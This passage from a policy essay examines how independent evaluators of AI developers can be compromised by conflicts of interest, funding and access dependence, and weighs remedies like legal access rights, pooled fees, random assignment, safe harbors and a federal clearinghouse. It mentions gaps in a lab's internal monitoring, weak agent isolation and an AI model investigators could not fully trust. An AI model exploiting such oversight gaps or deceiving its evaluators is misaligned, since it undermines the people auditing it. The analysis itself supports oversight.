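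METR said that it doesn't take funding from frontier labs and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. If so, no investigator was married to a board member during the work, and nothing in Curi's account suggests that the tie affected the findings. But METR has since agreed to do more work at OpenAI. The usual remedy would be to disclose the tie and keep that investigator off the project. OpenAI's protocols for the pilots cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

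People who move from a developer to an evaluator bring useful knowledge. METR said that some of the weaknesses it found at Anthropic would have been "highly non-obvious" without specific technical knowledge of the company's systems. The greater worry is that an evaluator may hope for a job at the company under review. Waiting periods help, but AI safety is a small field, and long waits would leave fewer qualified people to do the work.

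Evaluators from outside this group would also have conflicts of interest. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers could review each other's models. A competitor has no reason to go easy on a rival's model, but it has strong reasons to exaggerate the model's faults and copy what it sees.

### How the hope of future access can soften a report

Evaluators who depend on developers' invitations have to consider how their reports will affect future invitations. METR admits this in a footnote to the August report. The investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from bringing in outsiders after future incidents, and they write that such concerns "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive claims and conclusions.

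METR deserves credit for the admission, and its reasoning isn't selfish. If a blunt report led every developer to refuse outside investigators, the public would know less about the next incident. But a regulator can't tell how much milder the wording became. "OpenAI failed to isolate its agents" and "isolation could be stronger" might describe the same evidence, yet only the first would prompt a legislator to follow up.

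Reports can become milder even if no evaluator softens their findings to please a company. Suppose a developer works with eight evaluators who write bluntly and eight who write mildly, all equally competent. Each year, it invites back all the mild ones but only half of the blunt ones. After three years, it is working with eight mild evaluators and one blunt one. Every report may be honest, but the public no longer hears from most of the blunt evaluators.

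Publishing the terms of an evaluation is a partial defense against restrictions on the evaluator. Apollo and Transluce can both explain how their restrictions affected their conclusions, and Transluce will list the requests that OpenAI approved or declined. If OpenAI refused five of eight requests, for example, readers could give the report less weight. But publishing the terms doesn't help when a company refuses to give an evaluator any access.

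### Comparing the remedies

A legal right of access would be the most direct way to end evaluators' dependence on invitations from companies. American law already provides for on-site inspection of nuclear plants, banks and meat producers. Inspectors have less reason to worry about how an owner will react to their report if the owner can't turn them away. An AI inspection law would have to specify that access includes unreleased models, training records and staff, or companies could offer only a tour and a few documents.

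Europe's AI Office can already demand access to models, and Illinois will require developers to open their records to auditors. But a right of access doesn't ensure that evaluators are competent or independent. Under the Illinois law, the developer chooses and pays its auditor.

Pooled funding would address the payment problem. If five developers each paid $20 million a year into a common fund that paid the evaluators, an evaluator who criticized one developer wouldn't lose that developer's fee. But if contributions were voluntary, the industry could still cut off a strict evaluator's funding. The fund also wouldn't stop a company from choosing a friendly evaluator or refusing to share its data.

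If a regulator assigned evaluators at random, an idea in Anthropic's framework, companies could not choose mild ones. In the example of the 16 evaluators, the blunt ones would still do about half of the work. Brundage and colleagues suggest standardized terms of engagement for the same purpose. But an assigned evaluator would still need access, and the regulator could face political pressure to favor or punish a company.

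Legal protection would help researchers who test AI systems without a company's invitation. Brundage and colleagues propose "safe harbors" that protect good-faith safety research, provided auditors follow established best practices. Without that condition, a criminal could break into a system and claim to be studying it.

Outside evaluators most need guidance on reporting flaws when the testing can be illegal. A researcher who checks whether an image generator will produce child sexual abuse material could break the law if it does. Of the 12 flaw-reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues compared, only one gave guidance on such material. Many researchers also didn't know where to report other flaws, and some posted jailbreaks on social media. Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, a tool that lets a researcher send one report to several developers and coordinating bodies.

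Protected outsiders can be blunt because they don't need a company's goodwill. But they can usually test only public products from the outside, so they could have found a flaw in a released chatbot but not the gap in Anthropic's internal monitoring.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) combines several of these remedies. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors against minimum standards, help fund them through an industry fee, and assign them to audits as a neutral intermediary. The government would oversee the auditing firms directly. Garcia and Siegel Singh, who wrote the proposal, argue that private auditors should do the technical work because recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies.

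Their plan would prevent companies from choosing their own auditors and would make auditors less dependent on any one client. Its main weakness is that the fee is opt-in, so a developer that expected a bad result could stay out, even though a regulator would most want to examine that developer. Assigning an auditor also doesn't give it access unless developers have to cooperate. If political pressure has made agencies less reliable, a clearinghouse under government oversight could have the same problem.

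The strongest combination of rules would be a legal right of access, compulsory fees and evaluators assigned by someone other than the developer. Under those rules, OpenAI could not have picked its investigators in August or decided which weeks they could examine. But the three investigators would still have had more material than they could read, and would have needed help from an AI model they couldn't fully trust.
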